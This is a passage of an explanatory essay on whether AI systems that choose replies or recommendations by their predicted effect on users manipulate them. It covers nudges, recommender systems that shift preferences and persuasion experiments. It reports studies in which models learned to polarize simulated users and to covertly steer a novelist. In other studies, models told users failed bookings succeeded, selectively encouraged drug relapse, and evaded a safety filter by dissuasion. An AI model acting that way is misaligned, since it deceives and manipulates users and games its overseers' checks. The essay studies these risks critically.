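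Much of Hausman and Welch's argument concerns governments, which have a particular duty to treat citizens as people who direct their own lives. Companies don't have the same duty, but some related objections apply to them. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt sets out the objection that nudges are so inconspicuous that they give the nudger power that is hard to control. This problem is worse in private conversations, where no other user sees which questions the novelist received. Gingerich (2015) reports that Jeremy Waldron finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's advocacy of nudges. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but that a designer can then rely on their good reasoning to bring them to the designer's own ends. D would do this if all its questions were sensible.

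People's judgments about such cases may depend on whether they like the outcome. Dworkin describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which left-leaning participants tended to support a nudge when the researchers illustrated it with a liberal policy and oppose it when they used a conservative one. Right-leaning participants did the reverse. Anyone inclined to excuse D could test that judgment by imagining a chatbot that answers the same message from a hesitant user with questions designed to make her resign, because it predicts that she will flourish.

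### AI choice engines

Nudges often treat everyone alike, but Sunstein (2024) argues in *Brave New World?* that AI could tailor them. A *choice engine* would use people's answers about their situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. Sunstein begins with evidence that uniform measures help some people and harm others. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who have no trouble with self-control than on those who do. Some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use, and the average person in a large sample would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An engine with information about each user could help those who need it and leave the others alone.

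A choice engine could also correct *present bias*, the tendency to neglect one's own future. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel savings at 16 to 39 cents, though he notes that other research found buyers quite attentive to fuel costs. The engine could add up each car's costs and rank the cars as good, better and best. A mildly paternalistic version would only recommend, a moderately paternalistic one would add extra clicks and "are you sure?" messages, and a highly paternalistic one would forbid the options it rated bad for the user.

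D differs even from the moderate version, where the user can see the extra clicks. A choice engine gives recommendations to people who ask for them, and it can explain its ranking and show the other options. If the chatbot said it thought the novelist should wait, gave its reasons and also offered its opinion of the chapter, it would be giving ordinary advice.

It is also much harder to say that the novelist is making a mistake. Fuel savings are in dollars, so a system can calculate what a car buyer is overlooking, but a year of writing can't be priced that way. Sunstein himself says that impatience can provide a necessary push, for example to change jobs or complete a project. A system that treated the novelist's hurry as present bias might take away the push that would have got her book written.

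Sunstein acknowledges three dangers. A choice engine might rely on a few crude facts, such as age and income. Language models share some human biases and may have others of their own. And the people who build choice engines might want users' money or time and exploit the biases they claim to correct. To illustrate the third danger, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It supplied ten tactics, such as showing customers an even more expensive car first, along with some remarks about ethics. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) still argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity, but says that illiberal AI is "not merely imaginable; it is in place". He calls for legal safeguards in both papers.

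A chatbot that knew more about its user would weaken one traditional objection to paternalism. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong. The first is that they insult people's dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. The second is that they replace the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. This second reason weakens as the chatbot learns about the user, because the difference in knowledge shrinks.

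The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that Mill had another reason for leaving people to choose, one that better information does not weaken. He thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. A person who accepted an engine's advice for ten years might do well by every measure and become unable to decide without it. The essay cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work but 17 percent lower on an exam without it. This evidence is only suggestive, because learning mathematics is different from deciding how to live. The argument counts less against D than against an engine that gives verdicts, because D at least makes the novelist think through her plans, though she gets little practice in judgment if the questions all lead to one answer.

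### Manipulation that helps

Some philosophers would say that D wrongs the novelist even if it benefits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives an argument for this. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, beneficial manipulation would not be wrong in any respect. Yet people who object to paternalistic nudges usually still object after learning that the nudges work. A skeptic could reply that these people still suspect some hidden harm, such as a loss of trust. But the assumption that D leaves the novelist better off on balance already accounts for such harms to her, and she could still reasonably complain that the chatbot dodged her question.

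Manipulation can be wrong in some respect without being wrong overall. The entry describes Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. Irving seems to be protecting her autonomy, and few people would condemn him, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can explain both reactions by saying that Irving reduces her autonomy briefly but increases it overall.

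The same argument doesn't work for D, because the novelist has decided to resign. A chatbot would be doing what Irving did if it manipulated her into handing in her notice when she lost her nerve on Monday morning. D would resemble Irving's help only if she had earlier asked the chatbot to slow her down. A system that ranks replies by wellbeing alone also wouldn't be protecting Tonya's decision as such. If it predicted that she would be better off without her partner, it would steer her away from him whether or not she had decided to leave.

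Renzo argues that even manipulation like Irving's uses the other person, because it makes that person's reasoning serve the manipulator's ends. Irving might object that his only end is for Tonya to achieve hers. Renzo replies that making sure Tonya achieves her end is still Irving's end, and that he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own: "I am still imposing my end on you."

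Renzo's reply needs to distinguish Irving from a friend who is just as determined that Tonya should stay away and offers her a spare room. The friend shares Irving's goal but doesn't impose it, because Tonya can consider the offer and refuse. The difference is therefore in how Irving pursues the goal. This counts against D if the chatbot's questions work by unsettling the novelist, but much less if they simply help her think and the chatbot says why it is asking.

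### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss argues that when manipulation is wrong, the reason has relatively little to do with autonomy. The entry on manipulation divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away people's ability to choose, and usually depend on it. Second, autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless and some of it is valuable. Her main example is romantic love, in which people often charm each other and conceal things. Buss could therefore say that the novelist who postpones after reading D made her own decision and that D didn't make her less autonomous.

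One answer is to adopt a broader idea of autonomy. Even if false beliefs leave people's values and reasoning intact, they make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. On this view, D reduces the novelist's autonomy by depriving her of information she needs. But Dworkin points out that someone who chooses the wrong medicine because of inaccurate information fails to get well, yet it isn't obvious that her choice lacked autonomy. If it did, many ordinary decisions lack autonomy too.

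Defenders of autonomy can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as the kind involved in courtship, isn't wrongful to begin with. Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship may explain why. Lovers expect some charm and concealment, but a writer who asks for someone's opinion of her chapter expects to hear what they think.

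Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. On her view, anyone who objects to D has to identify a right that D infringes. Dworkin's inheritance example suggests that it is doubtful whether the novelist has a right to the chatbot's opinion of her chapter. It is easier to argue that she has a right not to be misled about whether the chatbot is trying to answer her. The chatbot would respect that right if it told her that it would rather not judge the chapter and that its questions were meant to make her think about waiting.

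### Who decides what counts as wellbeing?

Every defense of D relies on its score of 68, which depends on someone's decision about what to measure. Dworkin observes that if a person's good consists of things like health, income and freedom from depression, whether paternalism succeeds is a question of fact. If it also includes making one's own decisions, D deprives the novelist of something good even when all the other predictions about it come true. D scores only six points higher than C, which gives her the full assessment. If having that assessment when she decides is worth more than six points to her, and the score leaves this out, C is better for her.

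Giving autonomy some weight in the system's scoring wouldn't satisfy everyone, because the system could still override the user's choices whenever the predicted gain was large enough. Kantians often hold that adults have a right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. Dworkin summarizes their view as saying that denying adults this right treats them as means to their own good.

A company, a clinician and the novelist might each define the score differently. The company might count satisfaction, continued use or a low risk of bad publicity. Avoiding bad publicity favors caution, because a user who resigns with a chatbot's encouragement and goes broke is more likely to make the news than one who stays in her job and quietly regrets it. The novelist might count finished chapters, and the clinician might count symptoms. Counting symptoms makes sense in a crisis but less sense for a woman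 who isn't ill, since six months of worrying about money could raise her anxiety score even if she thought the writing was worth it.

Using the novelist's own standard is difficult because she may not have a settled one, and people sometimes misjudge what they want. Sunstein's choice engines are meant to steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. The Cosmos Institute objects that such an engine depends on a judgment about what counts as a bias. If the novelist's eagerness to resign is present bias, the engine should slow her down. If her earlier reluctance was status quo bias, an excessive attachment to how things are, it should hurry her along. She would experience either correction as help in finding out what she really wanted.

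Designers may also mistake unfamiliar priorities for errors. In a book, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire, quoted in the entry on manipulation, accuses them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Developers on steady salaries could make a similar mistake about someone who would give up a salary to write.

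A company could avoid some of this by letting the novelist say in advance what matters to her, or by asking her six months later how things have gone. But D may have influenced her later answer. If waiting has made her lose interest in writing, she may say she is content, and the system will count D as a success.

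## What do recommender systems show about changing what people want?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles someone sees next, can also change what that person wants. A recommender designed to satisfy people over months can find things they like, or it can change their tastes to something easier to supply. A *preference shift* is a change that the system causes in what a person wants.

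### Essays and outrage

In this invented example, a recommender can show a reader either essays or outraged posts. An essay is worth 0.6 to her every time. An outraged post is worth 0.5 at first, but each one she reads makes the next worth 0.05 more, up to a cap of 0.9. The recommender tries to maximize the total value to her of what it shows.

If the system looks only one round ahead, it always shows her an essay. Over five rounds, outrage earns 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.6 + 0.65 + 0.7 = 3.0, the same as five essays. Over six rounds outrage earns more, and over twenty it earns 16.2 compared with 12 for essays, because each outrage post from the ninth on is worth 0.9. Nobody told the system to change her, but over these longer periods it chooses outrage, which earns slightly less in the first two rounds and more later, once her tastes have shifted.

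The total of 16.2 is the sum of what each post was worth to her when she read it. Valuing all the posts by her tastes at the beginning, or by her tastes at the end, gives different totals.

| Judged by | Twenty essays | Twenty rounds of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes in each round | 12 | 16.2 |
| Her first tastes | 12 | 10 |
| Her last tastes | 12 | 18 |

By the tastes she started with, outrage is the worse choice. By the tastes it gave her, it is better by a wide margin.

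### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that learn to maximize long-term engagement. They call it *user tampering* when such a system manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions as part of its strategy to increase engagement.

In their analysis, a recommendation affects the system's reward through two causal paths. It affects whether the user clicks now, which is the path designers want the system to use. It also affects her tastes, which the system can't observe and which influence whether she clicks later. If changed tastes bring more clicks, the system has an incentive to change them, even though they aren't part of its reward.

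Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between having this opportunity and using it. A recommender exploits user tampering only if it would sometimes have made a different recommendation if it had learned in a world where recommendations didn't change users' tastes. In that world, the value for outrage would stay at 0.5, and even a recommender planning twenty rounds ahead would show essays.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to get more clicks by changing users' preferences. They trained a recommender on five simulated users with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing item and a 10 percent chance of clicking either of the others. Users' preferences could change in only one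 way, which was based on research into polarization. Seeing items from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75 percent.

With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing items for the rest of the session, and they clicked these more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't change, what he already liked. The same pattern appeared with users it hadn't been trained on.

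A much cruder strategy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and after that used whichever source had the best record so far. The algorithm therefore gained little by polarizing people, yet it learned to do so each time the researchers retrained it. However, this was a small simulation, and Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the polarizing effect into it. They acknowledge that the simulation reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform.

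One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's tastes predicts, instead of her actual clicks. The system would then get no extra reward for changing her tastes. But if she developed an interest in politics on her own, the system would keep treating her as if she had none.

### Forecasting a shift and penalizing it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The network estimates a person's current preferences from her history, and training adjusts it until those estimates predict her next choice well. Predicting choices from preferences requires an assumption about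 how the two are related, such as that people are more likely to pick what appeals to them more.

The trained model can then simulate a user. The new recommender offers a list of items, the model predicts which one she would choose, and that choice is added to the history the model uses to estimate her preferences in the next round. Many such runs can be used to forecast how a population's tastes would drift. A chatbot company with enough records could try something similar for reply D, by learning how earlier users' ambitions changed after replies that urged them to wait.

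Predicting how a user's preferences will drift doesn't establish whether the drift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few *safe shifts*, changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag any large departure from them rather than trying to define bad shifts. The simplest candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, which is ideally how her tastes would develop if she could consider everything on offer. Nobody can observe that, so they approximate it by how her tastes would develop if the recommendations were random.

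They train the new recommender to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\,\big]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the value of the item she chooses in round $t$, judged by the preferences in the brackets. These are her preferences at that moment ($u_t$), her initial ones ($u_0$), and those she would have had after random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. A recommender that reshapes people can still do well on the first term, but it will tend to lose on the others.

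In simulations, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by the natural ones. When training weighted all three equally, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that few companies would willingly accept. A recommender that optimized only one step ahead also shifted users' preferences, though less.

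Because the users were simulated, the researchers knew their true preferences and could check the forecasts. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, giving the unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A designer could rely on such a model to choose the better of two systems, but not to certify that either was harmless. Carroll and colleagues had also chosen a setting in which a recommender could do better by changing users' preferences, and they note that real settings may differ.

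In the essays example, the penalty puts essays ahead only if the reader's first tastes count more than 2.1 times as much as her current ones. With equal weight, outrage still wins by 26.2 to 24. Adding the random baseline makes things worse, because a recommender that showed outrage half the time would bring her to the 0.9 cap after about sixteen rounds, and her "natural" tastes would soon favor outrage too.

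### Whose preferences should the system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn to the question of which preferences a system should serve when it can change them. A *reward function* assigns a number to each thing the system might do, according to how good it is for the person. Most training methods assume that a person has one reward function and that it stays fixed. Here it depends on $\theta$, her state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The total over $H$ rounds is

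$$R_{\theta}(\text{round }1)+R_{\theta}(\text{round }2)+\dots+R_{\theta}(\text{round }H)$$

where each term is the value, to someone in state of mind $\theta$, of what the system does in that round and what comes of it. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which $\theta$ to put in it. Using the one she has in each round gives 16.2 for twenty rounds of outrage, using her first gives 10, and using her last gives 18.

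In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate them at −100 today, but at +100 once they had made him a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximizes his satisfaction, as he rates it in each round, will convert him if it plans more than two rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will always earn the most reward by changing the person's preferences if her average reward afterward can exceed the best average available without the change. For the reader of essays, the average is 0.9 with the change and 0.6 without it, and planning six rounds ahead is enough.

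They compare eight notions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. The table shows how each applies to the reader, assuming that without the recommender she would keep reading essays.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Choice over twenty rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each round | Outrage | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Outrage | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
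| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Essays | Can lock in tastes she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have developed without the system | Essays | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each round, with no influence on how it develops | Essays | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers in the present round only | Essays | Overlooks harm that appears later |
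| Privileged reward | Whichever state of mind the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | The designer has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could come to have | Essays | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. It allows the system to act only in ways that score at least as high as the system's absence under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these, the system must choose one that no alternative outscores under some of those reward functions without scoring lower under others. Showing her twenty rounds of outrage is ruled out because it scores 10 under her initial reward function, while the system's absence scores 12.

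Five of the eight notions pick essays, which seems right only because outrage is the acquired taste in this example. We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes in taste are good. Suppose the numbers stayed the same, but pop songs replaced essays and opera replaced outrage. A listener who enjoys opera a little more each time would end up with a richer musical life, yet the same five notions would keep the listener away from it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

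A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still change her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he led it. A system that followed his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Similarly, a chatbot that served only the novelist's present ambition would keep encouraging her to write even if she came to dread it.

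Shortening the system's horizon doesn't solve the problem in general either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses trust later, and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for that loss. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Final reward also has a real-world counterpart in chatbot ratings, because people rate a reply after it has already influenced them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either make moral judgments about which influence is acceptable or be so cautious that they risk doing nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of how to do it. Their results are proofs and toy examples. Like the two simulation studies, they show what a system could gain by changing people, but they don't measure how much real feeds change anyone.

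### What people see and how they feel

Experiments on real feeds measure a feed's effects on what people see, how they feel while looking at it, and what they think or want afterward. These effects are easy to confuse, but the evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the third.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One feed held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

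The tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. They also made readers feel angrier (0.27 SD), though slightly happier too (0.12 SD). When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the ranked tweets barely higher overall (0.06 SD) and the political ones lower (0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

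This suggests that outrage can increase engagement without changing anyone's tastes. People may react to an angry tweet and still say they would rather not see tweets like it, so rising engagement is weak evidence that they have come to want such tweets.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, keeping the top ten of each person's roughly twenty tweets. It was less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore show people more of what they already believe. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one avoided this, though twenty tweets is far fewer than a platform has to choose from.

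Those ratings came from a survey about individual tweets, so they can't show how long a feeling lasts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Unlike the people in Facebook's 2014 emotion experiment, these users had agreed to take part. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which scored political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between the parties. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed for one group and added more such posts for another. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

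An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports the effect on mood. People rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, and those who saw more were angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. Calm and excitement didn't change. A survey after the week of altered feeds found no significant effect on any emotion, so the changes in mood were probably brief.

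### What people think and want

Attitudes toward the other party did differ in that final survey. On a thermometer scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward people in the opposing party than their control group did, and users who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of rising hostility in the United States. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals that come within about 0.2 degrees of zero, and the survey took place just a day after the experiment.

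About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that users basically can't notice the re-ranking. The influence would have been covert if nobody had told participants about the study. The extension sorted posts by content without predicting anything about the person reading them, so it wasn't effect-based selection.

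*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on a larger scale. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election, with either one of the new rankings or the platform's own. On average, the new rankings lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect, and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and the people who used them reported more bad experiences on social media, so a feed that slightly reduces hostility between parties isn't necessarily more pleasant to use.

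Several earlier experiments had found no political effect. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political ads also found no effect on attitudes or polarization.

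*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why turning an algorithm off might do so little. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed. In this group, switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those switched to the algorithm, 25.2 percent considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

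For people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on these opinions. Neither switching it on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or their wellbeing.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organizations, and users who switched it on began following more conservative activists. They would keep seeing these accounts after going back to a chronological feed. By then, that feed contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the control group's did. The essays example has the same asymmetry because nothing in it lowers the value of outrage again.

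Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default algorithmic feed, and may have reacted differently for that reason. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved.

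It is unclear how much of this is a preference shift. An opinion about a criminal investigation is closer to a belief than to a want. Policy priorities and decisions to follow an account are closer to wants, but a user who follows a new activist may simply have discovered someone she would always have liked. None of these experiments shows that an algorithm changed people *because* that would make them easier to engage. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's standard, showing this would require comparing X's ranking with one that had learned in a world where posts had no effect on tastes.

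The debate about YouTube shows how easily people mistake existing tastes for new ones. Studies that Milli and colleagues summarize found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A popular earlier hypothesis held that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" toward extreme political videos. Someone who went looking for such videos can have much the same viewing history as someone the recommendations drew in.

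### Judging a change by the preferences it created

Even a company that could measure preference shifts perfectly would still have to decide which ones were good for people. The obvious method is to ask them afterward, but L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) raise a difficulty for it. They discuss the standard "as judged by themselves", which Sunstein and Thaler use to defend nudges. If a nudge changes what people value, their later approval may be a product of the nudge.

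After twenty rounds of outrage, the reader would judge by her new tastes that outrage had been the better choice, by 18 to 12. After twenty essays, she would still value outrage at 0.5 and would judge that essays had been the better choice, by 12 to 10. She would approve of either outcome, so her approval gives the recommender no reason to choose one over the other. Likewise, the novelist may be glad of her decision whether she waits or resigns.

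People's later approval of a change in what they want should count for something. Someone who came to love opera through lessons may still be right to value it. Paul describes *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent, that change people in ways they cannot fully appreciate in advance. If only earlier preferences counted, nobody could have good reason to welcome such a change.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values will change should weigh those of her past, present and future selves together. Suppose the reader's first tastes get a weight of $w$ and her last tastes $1-w$. Outrage then scores

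$$10w+18(1-w)=18-8w$$

against 12 for essays, so outrage wins unless her first tastes carry more than 75 percent of the weight. With equal weights it wins by 14 to 12. A method that adds up scores in this way also rewards whoever can make the later tastes more intense, since a stronger liking contributes more points.

Pettigrew writes about how a person should choose for herself. The novelist is entitled to decide that her future self matters as much as her present one. A company that sets those weights for her, and can also influence who her future self will be, needs further justification.

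### Preferences about preferences

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think that safe shifts and similar remedies overlook the fact that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes in them. No analysis of cause and effect can separate these changes from unwelcome ones, so designers would need to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, a viewer with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, and one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

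Meta-preferences could distinguish acquiring a taste for outrage from acquiring one for opera, which the numbers could not do. The reader probably doesn't want to become someone who enjoys outrage, while the listener may have put on opera in order to acquire the taste. Ashton and Franklin add that people also care *how* their preferences change. The novelist might accept losing interest in writing after a year of trying it, but object to losing it because a chatbot's questions wore her down.

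They suggest that a recommender that can predict such a change should ask the user about it first, much as film ratings let people avoid what they don't want to see. She could then use the prediction to make her own choice.

But the user's answers can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Her first request expressed a preference about which of her later wishes should count. The second may come from the weakness she was guarding against, or she may have thought it over and changed her mind. An assistant that always enforced the first request would leave her no way to revise it.

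Ashton and Franklin regard meta-preferences as more stable than passing wants, but still open to change. A chronic illness can change them, and a recommender might too. It could alter a user's meta-preferences first, then change her preferences with her approval. For example, a chatbot could persuade the novelist that wanting to write is childish, ask whether she would like help outgrowing it, and accurately record that she said yes.

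## Do replies chosen for their effect help real users?

A chatbot can tailor every sentence to one reader, whereas the feed experiments changed which posts people saw. Choosing a chatbot's replies by their predicted effect shifts real people's opinions, at least for a while. The results for wellbeing are much weaker. In trials lasting three or four weeks, the chatbots that people enjoyed most had no measurable benefit for their mental health, and some left people more attached to the chatbot or less satisfied with their social lives.

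### Persuasion by scored replies

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor of persuasiveness on 56,283 conversations between UK adults and a chatbot arguing for a political position. They tested it in two experiments with 27,605 and 19,812 new participants. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for up to ten turns, and rated it again. In some conversations the predictor chose each reply from 12 or 20 candidates, and in others the system sent the model's ordinary reply.

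With open models, choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness moved opinions by a further 2.32 points, but the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 points. A small Llama model went from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, which made it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. With commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the predictor less to choose from.

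A simple formula shows why that would matter. If forecasts and true effects both follow a bell curve, then sending the candidate with the best forecast, rather than one at random, gains on average

$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects among the candidates. The last factor, $m_N$, is how far the best of $N$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight add only about 15 percent. If the candidates hardly differ, $\sigma$ is close to zero and even a perfect predictor gains almost nothing.

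If $\rho$ is negative, choosing the reply with the best forecast does harm, and drafting more candidates increases the harm. In the novelist's table, the correlation between mood right after reading and wellbeing in six months is about −0.5. A system that used her mood to forecast her wellbeing would send reply B, which scores 45 on wellbeing, while a reply picked at random would score about 59 on average.

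The political predictor favored replies with more factual claims, though nobody trained it to prefer false ones. The conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of selecting replies without regard to accuracy, much as Klenk's account of manipulation would suggest.

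Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, without any scoring of replies. Later work has relied on that instruction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders who could win up to £1,000. The chatbots moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. Their main advantage was that they wrote more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. A chatbot limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

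Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If a system learned from users' reactions, those reactions would give little sign that it had started to mislead them.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people who rated the same positions again, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The novelist's six-month forecast covers a similar span. A predictor trained on what people say right after a conversation would have overestimated the chatbots' later effect almost sevenfold.

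### Training on users' approval

Political persuasion has a stated target, but a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may want only satisfied users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up to encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

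That model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The researchers then mixed in safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. The models' test scores improved, but the harmful behavior hardly declined.

Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a second setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and it learned to earn approval by saying that the booking had gone through. When the training data was filtered, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Reply D works similarly, and such questions were harder for the filter to detect than a lie.

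The researchers also let a trained model reason in writing before it answered. Its reasoning almost always defended the harmful reply as good for the user, although training had rewarded only approval. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who found "this will help her" in the chatbot's notes on the novelist would have little reason to believe it.

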